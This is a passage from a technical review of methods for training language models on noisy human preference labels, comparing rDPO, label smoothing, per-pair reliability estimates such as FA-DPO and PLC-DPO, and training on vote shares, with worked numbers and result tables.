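A flipped label on an easy pair usually ends up in the first row, where rDPO gives it more weight than the plain loss does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction when a label has flipped. They argue that most labels have not flipped, so the extra weight on correct labels outweighs this effect.

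The correction exactly offsets the label noise on average when careful annotators would all agree. Suppose the model already favors the right answer by a margin of 4 and 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1). A correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.143, and a flipped label pushes it down with a weight of 1.107. The average is 0.9 × 0.143 − 0.1 × 1.107 = 0.018, the weight that a clean label would have under the plain loss. This average is small because the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, but the standard deviation of a single push is 0.375, about 21 times the average. At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation rises to 2.45.

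### The error bound and its assumptions

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rDPO policy's average true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most a quantity of order

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters in the policy and n is the number of preference pairs. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for plain DPO on clean labels. To match that bound with noisy labels, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

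| Flip rate ε | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 25 |

The multiplier compares two upper bounds, so the actual ratio may differ. The theorem covers rDPO and DPO, so it doesn't by itself show that cDPO does worse.

The bound also requires a log-linear policy, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing term. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. The answers sampled from the reference model must cover every direction in the feature space. For neural networks in general, the researchers bound the parameter error, but with a term that does not shrink as n grows.

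The proof also makes the less visible assumption that parameters and scores are bounded. This caps the margin at some value M, and the bound's hidden constant grows with e^M. The constant includes a factor that is 4 when M is near 0, 57 when M is 4 and about 22,000 when M is 10. DPO's bound contains the same factor, so the comparison between the two still holds. But the theorem doesn't cover margins that grow without limit.

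The trainer must also know ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. Models can still be compared by accuracy when some held-out labels are flipped. At ε = 0.1, a model that is right on 80% of clean labels agrees with 74% of noisy ones on average, and a better model still scores higher. However, accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so the value that gives the highest accuracy may not be the true flip rate.

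In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) estimate flip rates by training a network on the noisy labels, finding the examples it classifies most confidently and treating its remaining uncertainty on those examples as the flip rate. For preferences, this would mean finding pairs on which every careful annotator would agree and assuming that annotators make mistakes equally often on harder pairs. Small errors in the estimate did little harm in their experiments, but estimating the flip rates still lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on one dataset, and they call estimation the bottleneck.

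A single ε may also misdescribe the noise. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, extend rDPO to a method that scores answers one segment at a time. They assert that whole preferences don't flip in practice, and model the noise as small errors in the segment scores.

### A loss with no lower limit

The plain loss on a single label has no finite best margin, but it can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With ε = 0.1, the rDPO loss keeps falling, from about −0.48 at a margin of 4 to −2.5 at a margin of 20, and its gradient weight never drops below 0.125. At a margin of 10, the plain loss has a gradient weight of 0.00005, so rDPO pushes nearly 3,000 times as hard on a pair the model has already learned. If that pair's only label is flipped, rDPO pushes just as persistently toward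 the wrong answer.

More labels help only if they disagree enough. Whenever the recorded share for an answer is above 1 − ε, the average target exceeds 1 and the loss has no lower limit. In the running example, ten labels would all favor A about 14% of the time. The same problem can arise across a large group of similar pairs on which every careful annotator would agree. If exactly 10% of the labels are flips, the average target is 1, as with clean labels. But in roughly half of such groups, chance leaves slightly fewer than 10% flipped, and the loss is unbounded even though the network pools the whole group. In practice, shared weights and early stopping limit the margins, as with plain DPO, but here the gradient that increases the margins doesn't shrink toward zero as they grow.

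This problem comes from combining the correction with the logistic loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction applies to IPO's squared loss, where it gives

h² − h/(1 − 2ε) + ¼.

That expression has its minimum at h = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), which is 0.625 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary IPO, so corrected IPO keeps a finite target margin. They also propose correcting SLiC's hinge loss, but Natarajan and colleagues point out that the corrected version is no longer convex.

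As ε approaches one half, the linear term dominates and the rDPO loss approaches a straight line. At ε = 0.4, every gradient weight lies between 2 and 3, so at least two thirds of each weight is constant, regardless of what the model has learned. Patrini and colleagues tested a straight-line loss, called the unhinged loss, on deep networks. They report that it can't be used alone, because training did not converge with too little regularization and converged to very poor solutions with too much. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the network's outputs, just before the loss made it usable. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' runs at ε = 0.4 show no collapse over 1,000 steps, so the comparison suggests only that rDPO might fail in longer or less restrained training.

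### Evidence from corrected classifiers

Patrini and colleagues also compared the two ways of correcting for flipped labels. Backward correction, their name for Natarajan and colleagues' method, applies the inverse of the noise process to the loss. Forward correction applies the noise process to the model's predictions and compares the result with the recorded label. When there are two possible answers and one flip rate, backward correction is the rDPO loss and forward correction is the exact likelihood.

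The experiments used several standard datasets with randomly corrupted labels, and both methods were given the true noise rates. The table shows test accuracy under symmetric noise, meaning noise that was equally likely for every class.

| Task and share of labels corrupted | Plain loss | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits, 20% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| IMDb film reviews, simple network, 10% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
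| IMDb film reviews, recurrent network, 10% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 14 layers, 20% | 83.7% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 32 layers, 20% | 86.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 44 layers, 20% | 57.9% | 55.1% | 64.0% |

Backward correction did worse than the uncorrected loss in five of the six tests, even though it used the true noise rate and its loss matched the clean-label loss on average. Forward correction, which guarantees only that the loss has its minimum in the same place as the clean-label loss, did better than the uncorrected loss in five of the six.

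Patrini and colleagues consider it important in practice that forward correction needs no explicit matrix inverse. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) likewise credits forward correction with avoiding the numerical instability of inversion. For a preference pair, though, inversion only requires dividing by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 when ε = 0.1 and causes no numerical trouble. The larger variance of the rDPO loss and its lack of a lower bound are more plausible sources of difficulty.

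These results don't carry over directly to preference pairs. The photograph tests had 10 or 100 classes and a single run each. The film reviews, with two classes, are the closest match, and there the differences were small and varied in direction. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model favors its first choice, which rDPO is supposed to restore.

### How many labels the correction needs

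Unbiasedness matters more when a model can average over many labels. Suppose n independent labels bear on the judgment in the running example, where the right target is 0.9. The mean squared error of the average target then depends on n as follows, with α = ε = 0.1:

| Labels n | Plain loss | Smoothed loss | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

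Smoothing is the most accurate with up to three labels, the plain loss with four to twelve, and rDPO with thirteen or more. rDPO's correction removes a bias that more labels can't remove, but dividing by 1 − 2ε increases the random error. At ε = 0.4, rDPO would need 58 labels to become more accurate than the plain loss on this judgment.

Flips destroy information, so some increase in the number of labels needed is unavoidable. Even when the trainer knows the flip rate, estimating the 90% preference from labels with 10% flips takes 2.56 times as many labels as estimating it equally precisely from clean ones. The 1.56 in the error bound applies to a preference near one half.

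### Which answer comes out ahead

A defender of smoothing can reply that neither label flips nor smoothing changes which answer is preferred, as long as both rates are below one half. Natarajan and colleagues prove for classification that if both classes have the same flip rate, below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the clean ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a trainer who only wants to know which answer is better needs no correction.

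Patrini and colleagues add an important condition about model flexibility. Earlier work shows that even mild symmetric noise can reduce simple models, typically linear ones, to close to random guessing. A language model is far more flexible, but it learns from a finite dataset. DPO and reinforcement learning also need the strength of a preference, not just its order, because the strength determines how far the policy should move from its reference.

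The order can change when the flip rates are unequal. In one test on film reviews, Patrini and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels for one sentiment and 5% for the other. By Natarajan and colleagues' formula, a review must then have a true probability above 82% of having the first sentiment before most of its recorded labels would show it. With the simple network, the plain loss reached 58.1% accuracy and backward correction reached 82.1%, a far larger gain than in any of the symmetric tests.

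Preference data could have a similar imbalance, for example if annotators often overlook a good short answer but rarely overlook a good long one. Then the recorded majority would sometimes be wrong. But rDPO, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues define it, has one flip rate. Like smoothing, it leaves an even split even and never reverses a majority. It can't correct these errors unless the trainer distinguishes short answers from long ones and gives each its own rate, as Natarajan and colleagues' original formula allows.

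### Positive and negative smoothing rates

Classification researchers had a similar disagreement a few years before the work on preferences. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) cite a 2020 report by Lukasik and colleagues that label smoothing makes models more robust to noisy labels, but they found that the advantage disappeared when the noise was heavy. On small datasets with artificially flipped labels, ordinary smoothing did best at low noise rates, and negative smoothing rates became more competitive as the noise increased.

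Their explanation treats flips as smoothing that has already happened. Suppose a rate α* would be best if all labels were clean. The total softening should then equal α*, and since flips contribute part of it, the trainer should add only

α = (α* − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If α* is zero, this is −ε/(1 − 2ε), the negative rate at which smoothing becomes rDPO. The best rate depends on both quantities:

| Flip rate ε | Best α when α* = 0 | Best α when α* = 0.1 |
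|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.333 | −0.167 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −1.5 |

In the third row, a trainer who would smooth clean labels at 0.1 should use the plain loss on labels with 10% flips. A positive smoothing rate is right only when α* exceeds ε. On this analysis, the reason to smooth must be something other than the flips, such as overconfidence.

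Wei and colleagues also warn that a negative rate may make a network confident in wrong predictions, and their bound on the gap between the loss on a sample and the expected loss grows as the rate becomes more negative. They recommend starting with the plain loss and switching to a negative rate later. Networks tend to learn clean and easy examples first, so by then the model's confidence in the patterns it has learned should be better justified.

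The formula averages over the flips, as if each judgment had many labels. With a single label considered alone, the answer reverses. By the mean squared error measure, the best smoothing rate for the running example is 0.18 when no labels flip. With 10% flips it rises to

0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.244,

because a less reliable label deserves less trust when there is nothing to average it with. Wei and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which similar examples recur often enough that their noisy labels already form a softened distribution. Whether flips call for more smoothing or less therefore depends on how many labels the network in effect averages for each judgment.

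## The case for treating each pair according to its own reliability

Smoothing and rDPO both shift every pair's gradient weight by the same constant. This works if mistakes are equally likely on every pair, but annotators probably make more mistakes when the answers are long or confusing than when the choice is obvious. Suppose careful annotators would all agree, and the flip rate is 2.5% on the easy four fifths of pairs and 40% on the hard fifth, for an average of 10%. The right target for a single label is then 0.975 on an easy pair and 0.6 on a hard one. Smoothing at α = 0.1 sets both to 0.9, which softens the labels on easy pairs too much and those on hard pairs too little. Where a label is wrong, a target of 0.9 still favors the wrong answer. The alternative is to estimate how reliable each label is and use that estimate to decide whether to keep, soften, ignore or reverse it.

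### Ten reward models vote on each label

Wang and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which has about 170,000 comparisons, and held out a tenth for validation. They trained ten reward models, each based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the same pairs in different random orders. For every pair, they averaged the ten models' margins and called the result the pair's preference strength.

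About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average favored the answer the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on that label. One such pair, about how to study efficiently, had a strength of −5.86. The annotator had preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice. At the other extreme, a pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address to an answer that supplied an address had a strength of 9.16. Many other pairs had strengths close to zero.

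Wang and colleagues checked the votes by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs and comparing its choices with the recorded labels in groups of 500. The last column below gives the margin that would reproduce each agreement rate.

| Validation pairs | Recorded label agrees with GPT-4 | Matching margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 16.4% | −1.63 |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| Highest strength | 95.6% | 3.08 |

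Smoothing at α = 0.1 sets a target margin of 2.20 for all three groups. If GPT-4 were always right, that target would be somewhat too low for the highest group, far too high for the middle one and in the wrong direction for the lowest. Reversing all 500 labels in the lowest group would correct 418 and make the other 82 wrong.

The ten models share their training pairs and their starting point and differ only in the order of training, so their votes are not independent. Their agreement shows that a verdict doesn't depend on that order, but it can't reveal a mistake that all ten learned from the data. GPT-4 is a better check because it is separate from the ten, but it is only one model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are imperfect.

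### Reversing labels, smoothing them and adding margins

Wang and colleagues next sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest did much better. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths turned them into useful training data. A method that discards suspicious pairs would lose that information.

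Smoothing had quite different effects in different parts of the data:

- In the lowest tenth, it reduced the harm from labels that were probably wrong, as reversing them did.
- In the fourth tenth from the bottom, where the two answers were about equally good, it had almost no effect.
- In the highest tenth, it improved validation performance substantially. Under the plain loss, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell to near zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning superficial patterns.

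Smoothing helped in the highest tenth, where the labels look most trustworthy, which is hard to explain if it mainly corrects for wrong labels. The gradient weights suggest a reason. On ambiguous pairs smoothing mostly slows learning, but on easy pairs the margin soon passes its best value and smoothing starts to hold it back. The benefit in the highest tenth looks like protection against overconfidence. But each of these models was trained on only about 15,000 pairs of one kind, so the result doesn't show how much it would help to smooth the labels of the same pairs in a mixed dataset.

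The researchers also tested an adaptive margin, which asks for a larger reward difference on pairs with a higher strength. Their printed formula subtracts the strength outside the logistic function, where it would not change the gradient. Their description makes sense if the strength μ belongs inside:

loss = −log σ(h − μ).

With this loss, the singer's address pair still has a weight of 0.98 when its margin reaches 5, compared with 0.007 under the plain loss, so training keeps widening the gap. For the pair about studying, a strength of −5.86 lowers the weight at h = −5.86 from 0.997 to 0.5. The adaptive margin thus also adjusts each pair according to its reliability. On strong pairs it has the opposite effect to smoothing, but Wang and colleagues found that combining the two worked especially well in the highest tenth.

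For the full dataset they compared five ways of training:

| Method | Treatment of noisy labels | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No |
| Flip | Reversed | No |
| Margin | None | Yes |
| Flip + Margin | Reversed | Yes |
| Soft Label + Margin | Smoothed where strength is negative | Yes |

The last method smooths only about a quarter of the pairs, and always combines smoothing with the margin. The closest comparison, between Margin and Soft Label + Margin, tests the effect of smoothing the suspicious labels. None of the five methods smooths every label at one rate, so the experiment can't show whether cDPO's approach works or how it compares with smoothing selected pairs.

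Baseline and Margin scored highest on the original validation labels. Their scores peaked at around 4,500 training steps, near the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined. Wang and colleagues attribute their lead to fitting errors that the training and validation labels share. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, these two methods fluctuated considerably, while the three methods that reversed or smoothed noisy labels were steadier and did better overall.

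The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model to make the effect of each reward model easier to see. With Baseline and Margin, the policy's distance from the reference model rose rapidly and erratically late in training. With the other three reward models, it rose linearly, and the perplexity of the outputs (how improbable they are under a language model) stayed relatively stable.

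GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers. All four modified methods clearly beat the baseline on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful output, but the improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests. Margin did well on the harmful prompts without correcting any labels, so correcting noisy labels can't explain the whole gain there.

Wang and colleagues state that reversing and smoothing labels help "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". They say they also tried standard methods for noisy labels, most of which assume that errors are unrelated to an example's content, and judged them poorly suited to preferences. They describe their evaluation as incomplete, and they used only one model size. Their evidence supports targeted correction more than smoothing, and their method depends on training ten reward models before the main training begins.

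### A flip probability that depends on the pair

Newer methods estimate reliability during training instead of holding a vote beforehand. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start from the exact likelihood under random flips. Their method, FA-DPO, replaces the single flip rate ε with a separate one, ε_x, for each pair. The loss becomes

loss = −log[(1 − ε_x)σ(h) + ε_xσ(−h)].

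A small logistic model estimates ε_x from three kinds of feature:

- The length of the two answers, as an average and as an absolute difference. Longer answers are more tiring to compare.
- The log-probability of the answers under the model being trained, again as an average and a difference. People may find improbable text harder to follow.
- The implicit DPO reward of the two answers, as an average and a difference. The absolute difference is the size of the margin without its sign.

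The effect on a pair depends on both ε_x and the margin. Xu and colleagues' formula gives these gradient weights:

| Margin h | ε_x = 0.01 | ε_x = 0.1 | ε_x = 0.5 | ε_x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.627 | 0.124 | 0 | −0.013 |
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0 | −0.300 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0 | −0.050 |

At ε_x = 0.5 the label carries no information and the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training favors the answer that the annotator rejected. A label to which the model assigns low probability keeps most of its influence (0.627) if the logistic model predicts that the pair is easy to judge, and loses most of it (0.124) if errors are reasonably common on such pairs. cDPO at α = 0.1 gives both labels a weight of 0.882.

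None of the features changes when the two answers are swapped. FA-DPO can therefore model a higher annotator error rate on pairs with very different lengths, but not a tendency for those errors to favor the longer answer. Modeling that tendency would require separate flip rates for the two directions.

After a warm-up that uses an early version of the language model, training alternates between the language model and the flip model. The warm-up works because networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit individual errors. The researchers tested it on a dataset of Anthropic's prompts with improved preferred answers. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

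The difficulty is that a recorded label doesn't reveal whether a weak preference or an unreliable annotator produced it. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the probability of a recorded label for A is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε_x)(2p − 1).

The data depend only on the product of the two brackets. The recorded share of 82% in the running example could also come from unanimous agreement with 18% of labels flipped. FA-DPO can separate such cases only because it assumes that the flip rate depends on the few features it uses, and that assumption may be wrong.

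Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model's parameters converge to the right values if the language model's preference probabilities are right. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't guarantee that alternating between the two models from a poor start will work. The convergence proof also requires every true preference to be some distance from an even split, which excludes close calls.

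The experimental setup favors the method in a similar way. To create noisy data, Xu and colleagues applied a randomly initialized logistic model to the same kinds of feature that FA-DPO's flip model uses, and reversed every pair it gave a flip probability above 0.8. They then restricted FA-DPO to length features so that its flip model would not match perfectly. FA-DPO's large leads over cDPO on flipped data were measured with errors of this kind, and nobody knows how closely real annotators' errors follow such a rule.

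### The probability that a label is right

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2026, relies less on features of the pair and more on whether the label fits what the model has learned. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) say that it reweights the recorded and reversed preferences using a posterior in the style of expectation–maximization (EM). A posterior is a probability revised in light of evidence, here the probability that a label is right given the model's current margin. EM is a standard procedure for data with a hidden variable, and alternates between estimating that variable and fitting the model.

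If labels are flipped at random at rate ε, a round of EM for preference pairs would start by holding the model fixed and computing, for each pair, the probability w that its label is right. This is 1 minus the flip probability that the exact likelihood uses as its correction.

Next, hold w fixed and take a training step on

loss = −w log σ(h) − (1 − w) log σ(−h).

This is the smoothed loss with a separate smoothing rate for each pair, α = 1 − w. At ε = 0.1 and h = −4, that rate is 0.858. The target for the recorded choice is therefore below one half, and the label counts as evidence for the other answer. A full EM procedure would also set ε to the average of the flip probabilities and repeat.

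While w is fixed, the gradient weight is σ(−h) − (1 − w), the same as under the exact likelihood. In this simple form, EM is another way of optimizing that likelihood and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Its practical advantage is that the trainer can apply the same weights to other preference losses, as Cho and colleagues say RE-PO does.

### A third category for uninformative pairs

A label that can only be right or wrong leaves no room for two answers that are equally good. Cho and colleagues designed PLC-DPO to add that case. It treats each label as clean, flipped or tied, and works in five steps:

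1. Compute the pair's DPO margin h.
2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their standard deviation. The result, z, measures how well the model agrees with this label compared with others.
3. Score the three cases. The clean score rises with z, the flip score falls with z, and the tie score is highest at z = 0. A softmax converts the scores into three weights that add up to 1.
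4. Combine three losses using these weights: −log σ(h) for clean, −log σ(−h) for flip and log(1 + e^|h|) for tie. The tie loss is lowest at h = 0, so it pulls the margin back toward indifference in either direction.
5. Blend the result with plain DPO. Training uses only plain DPO at first, and afterward the correction counts for more on pairs where one of the three weights dominates.

Step 2 makes a pair's weights depend on how its margin compares with the others. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and one pair has a margin of 1. The model agrees with its label, giving the recorded choice a probability of 73%, but z is −1. If the three cases start with equal weight and the settings that control how sharply the scores change are both 1, PLC-DPO puts 0.79 of the weight on flip. Starting weights that favor clean labels reduce this problem, and the averages Cho and colleagues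 report suggest theirs do. Even so, a correct label on a difficult pair can look flipped just because the model is less sure of it than of most others.

The tie category has less influence than its role suggests. With equal starting weights and equal settings, the tie weight peaks at one third when z = 0, where the other two weights are also one third. No case dominates there, so step 5 applies plain DPO in full to the kind of pair that the tie loss should neutralize. When Cho and colleagues ran a trained model on pairs whose answers had identical scores, the average tie weight was 0.094, compared with 0.084 on ordinary pairs. The flip weight rose more, from 0.127 to 0.194.

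Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, lead to a similar conclusion. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with plain DPO, averaged over four test sets. The rate fell to 57.6% without the tie case and 51.6% without the flip case. These results come from single runs, and in a separate check, win rates on one test set had a standard deviation of 7 points between random seeds, so the tie case may have added nothing here. It might matter more when ties are common. When the researchers replaced 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 68.5%, compared with 58.3% with no added ties.

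### Filtering and learned weights

ROPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, does less to reinterpret labels. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026), ROPO reduces the gradients of uncertain pairs and alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering out suspected errors.

Qu and colleagues instead train a small second network to choose each pair's weight. Suppose labels for answer A have weight g⁺, labels for B have weight g⁻, and a share q of the labels favors A. The best margin is then

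log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g⁺/g⁻).

In the running example, labels for A must get about twice the weight of labels for B to bring the recorded 82% back to 90%. The weights can cancel the noise only if the network can identify which answer people really prefer.

Learned weighting usually relies on a small set of trusted labels, but Qu and colleagues do without one. They paraphrase a prompt by translating it into Chinese and back. If the language model's preference on the original prompt has at least 60% confidence, they use it as a provisional label. A second network then adjusts the training weights so that, after a trial update, the language model's preference on the paraphrase matches that label. This favors preferences that don't depend on the prompt's wording, but a model that always prefers the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

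Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random and reported the average weight the network gave to flipped and to unflipped pairs. The last column below shows the flipped pairs' share of the total weight, which is the flip rate that remains after weighting.

| Task and flip rate | Unflipped pairs | Flipped pairs | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.715 | 0.331 | 10% |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.565 | 0.413 | 33% |
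| Anthropic dialogues, 20% | 0.535 | 0.386 | 15% |
| Anthropic dialogues, 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% |

The weights halve the noise in the easiest setting and barely change it in the hardest. As errors become more common, the language model learns less, and the second network has less information to use.

### When a model judges its own labels

All of these methods rely partly on a model trained on the labels to judge which labels are reliable. A label that contradicts the model's prediction may be a mistake, but it may also be correct on a pair the model gets wrong, or reflect an annotator's sincere but unusual preference. The margin alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

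Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of the labels have negative strength, but this isn't evidence that a similar share are mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If every pair were equally contested and both groups voted alike, each annotator would side with the majority 75.5% of the time. A model that had learned every majority preference perfectly would then contradict 24.5% of the labels, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues observed, even if no annotator had made a mistake. Real pairs are not equally contested, so the close match is partly luck. GPT-4's disagreement with the negative-strength labels doesn't show that they are mistakes either, because a judge with typical tastes would reject sincere minority choices as readily as mistakes.

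Reversing labels is the harshest treatment. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that learns the majority view and reverses every label that contradicts it makes the data unanimous. The winner stays the same, so accuracy may not suffer and may even improve. But the strength of the preference is lost, and no disagreement remains to keep the margin finite. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues reversed the lowest tenth of the labels, the reward model's probabilities moved close to 0 and 1 in about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the baseline. They regard the faster convergence as a sign that the model is learning what people intended, which is reasonable if the reversed labels were slips. But if those labels were minority votes, the model has become more certain about questions on which people disagree.

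Difficult preferences are at risk for a different reason. Suppose one answer contains a confident falsehood that a careful annotator catches but the model doesn't detect. The label then goes against the model's learned preference for fluent, well-organized answers, so its margin is strongly negative. A posterior like the one above assigns the label a high probability of being flipped and reduces or reverses its influence, even though it's one of the most informative in the dataset. Xu and colleagues raise a related concern that selecting clean examples by their training loss can discard correct ones. OpenAI's summarization team found that dropping low-confidence labels generally didn't help.

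Cho and colleagues tested for self-confirmation, in which a model's early mistakes lead it to reject the labels that would have corrected them. They flipped 20% of the labels and found that a randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training left this figure unchanged and slightly improved the results, which suggests early errors were not spreading much. On held-out pairs with no added flips, the flip weight also predicted which labels would disagree with an independent reward model's preferences, with a similar score of 78%.

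These checks are reassuring about random flips, but a ranking that is right 73% of the time still affects many good labels. The average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unflipped pairs. There were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of their labels were probably already wrong, since the independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in its own test. The safeguards also matter, because without the initial plain DPO and the rule that holds back uncertain corrections, the 1.5-billion-parameter model won only 48.9% of comparisons with plain DPO.

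Qu and colleagues provide some evidence against the self-confirmation objection. They trained a version of their weighting network with trusted labels in place of the model's own provisional ones. With 40% of labels flipped, the version without trusted labels won 40.6% of its comparisons with DPO on the dialogues and 61.1% on the summaries. The version with trusted labels won 39.0% and 62.6%. So for random flips, using the model's own labels made little difference. But random flips are the easiest case because they contradict patterns that the rest of the data supports, whereas a minority's choices can form a pattern of their own.

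Cho and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref, the dataset in which annotators diverged on 39% of pairs, comes closest to testing how these methods treat real disagreement. The average tie weight was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs where annotators diverged and 0.100 where most of them called a tie. The weight rises with disagreement, as it should, and the difference is statistically clear across more than 10,000 pairs, but a rise of 0.01 makes little practical difference to a contested pair. The analysis also measures only how the method would treat such pairs, not whether training on them preserves the minority's view. The four studies' win rates can't show that either, because each comes from a single AI judge, and a judge that shares the majority's tastes would not detect that loss. A direct test would compare the corrected model's probabilities with the votes of several annotators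 on the same pair.

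## The case for training on the share of votes

When several annotators have judged the same pair, a trainer can use the share of votes for each answer as the training target. If seven of ten choose answer A, the target for A is 0.7. The model learns to reproduce the disagreement, which supporters of this approach believe mostly reflects real differences between people or between ways of reading a prompt. Methods that use a model's own predictions to check each label tend to treat a minority vote as a likely mistake.

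Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target, not a noisy reading of one right answer. A classifier already outputs a probability for each class, so reducing the votes to a single label discards information the model could represent. They compared training on vote distributions with training on majority labels for three tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither), politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Training on the votes reduced the KL divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions, by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the figures in its results table average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference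 task and did not change significantly on the others. Singh and colleagues also recommend the approach for preferences, but none of their tasks used preference pairs.

### Nine to one and five to five

Suppose ten annotators judge two pairs of answers, splitting nine to one on the first and five to five on the second. If the dataset records only one winner per pair, smoothing at α = 0.1 gives that winner a target of 0.9 in both cases, although half the annotators preferred the other answer on the second pair. Training on vote shares gives targets of 0.9 and 0.5.

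If p is the share of votes for A and h is the margin in favor of A, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).

Training on the share of votes p for the preferred response is the same as using the smoothed loss with α = 1 − p, so each pair has its own smoothing rate. The margin that minimizes the loss is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a nine-to-one split, 0.85 for seven to three and 0 for five to five.

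Entering the ten votes as ten separate records and averaging the plain loss over them gives the same loss. Training on vote shares is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood applied to every vote, with no deliberate softening. For the same reason, a unanimous pair still has a target of 1 and an infinite best margin. A trainer can avoid this by adding half a vote to each side. Three votes to none then gives a target of 0.875, and ten to none gives 0.955, so the adjustment has less effect as votes accumulate.

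Adding voters does not remove the effect of accidental flips from the share of votes, but a trainer who knows the flip rate can apply the rDPO correction to the share.

### How precise a share is

The standard error of a share from n independent annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the whole population. With few annotators it is large:

| Annotators | Standard error, 50% preference | Standard error, 90% preference | Chance that an even split looks unanimous |
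|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9 points | 17.3 points | 25% |
| 5 | 22.4 points | 13.4 points | 6.3% |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points | 0.2% |

Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so they can't distinguish a near-even split from a mild preference. Their share is still a better target than one smoothed label. For a 90% preference with no recording errors, the share's mean squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.064 for a single label smoothed at α = 0.1. These figures treat the annotators as a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. Votes from ten workers in a company's screened pool estimate how that pool would vote, which may differ from how users would.

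### Smoothing as a control

Collecting many votes is expensive and smoothing needs no extra votes, so advocates of training on vote shares need to show that a well-chosen smoothing rate doesn't work as well. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two methods on natural language inference rather than preference pairs. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 items with 100 annotators each. Kohli trained models on the majority label, on the majority label smoothed at five rates, and on the full distribution of votes.

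Kohli gives each smoothing rate as the weight w, following the convention in image recognition. With three classes, w = 0.3 gives the majority label a target of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The table shows selected results. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is least certain about the items that divide people most.

| Training target | KL divergence from the votes (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
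|---|---|---|
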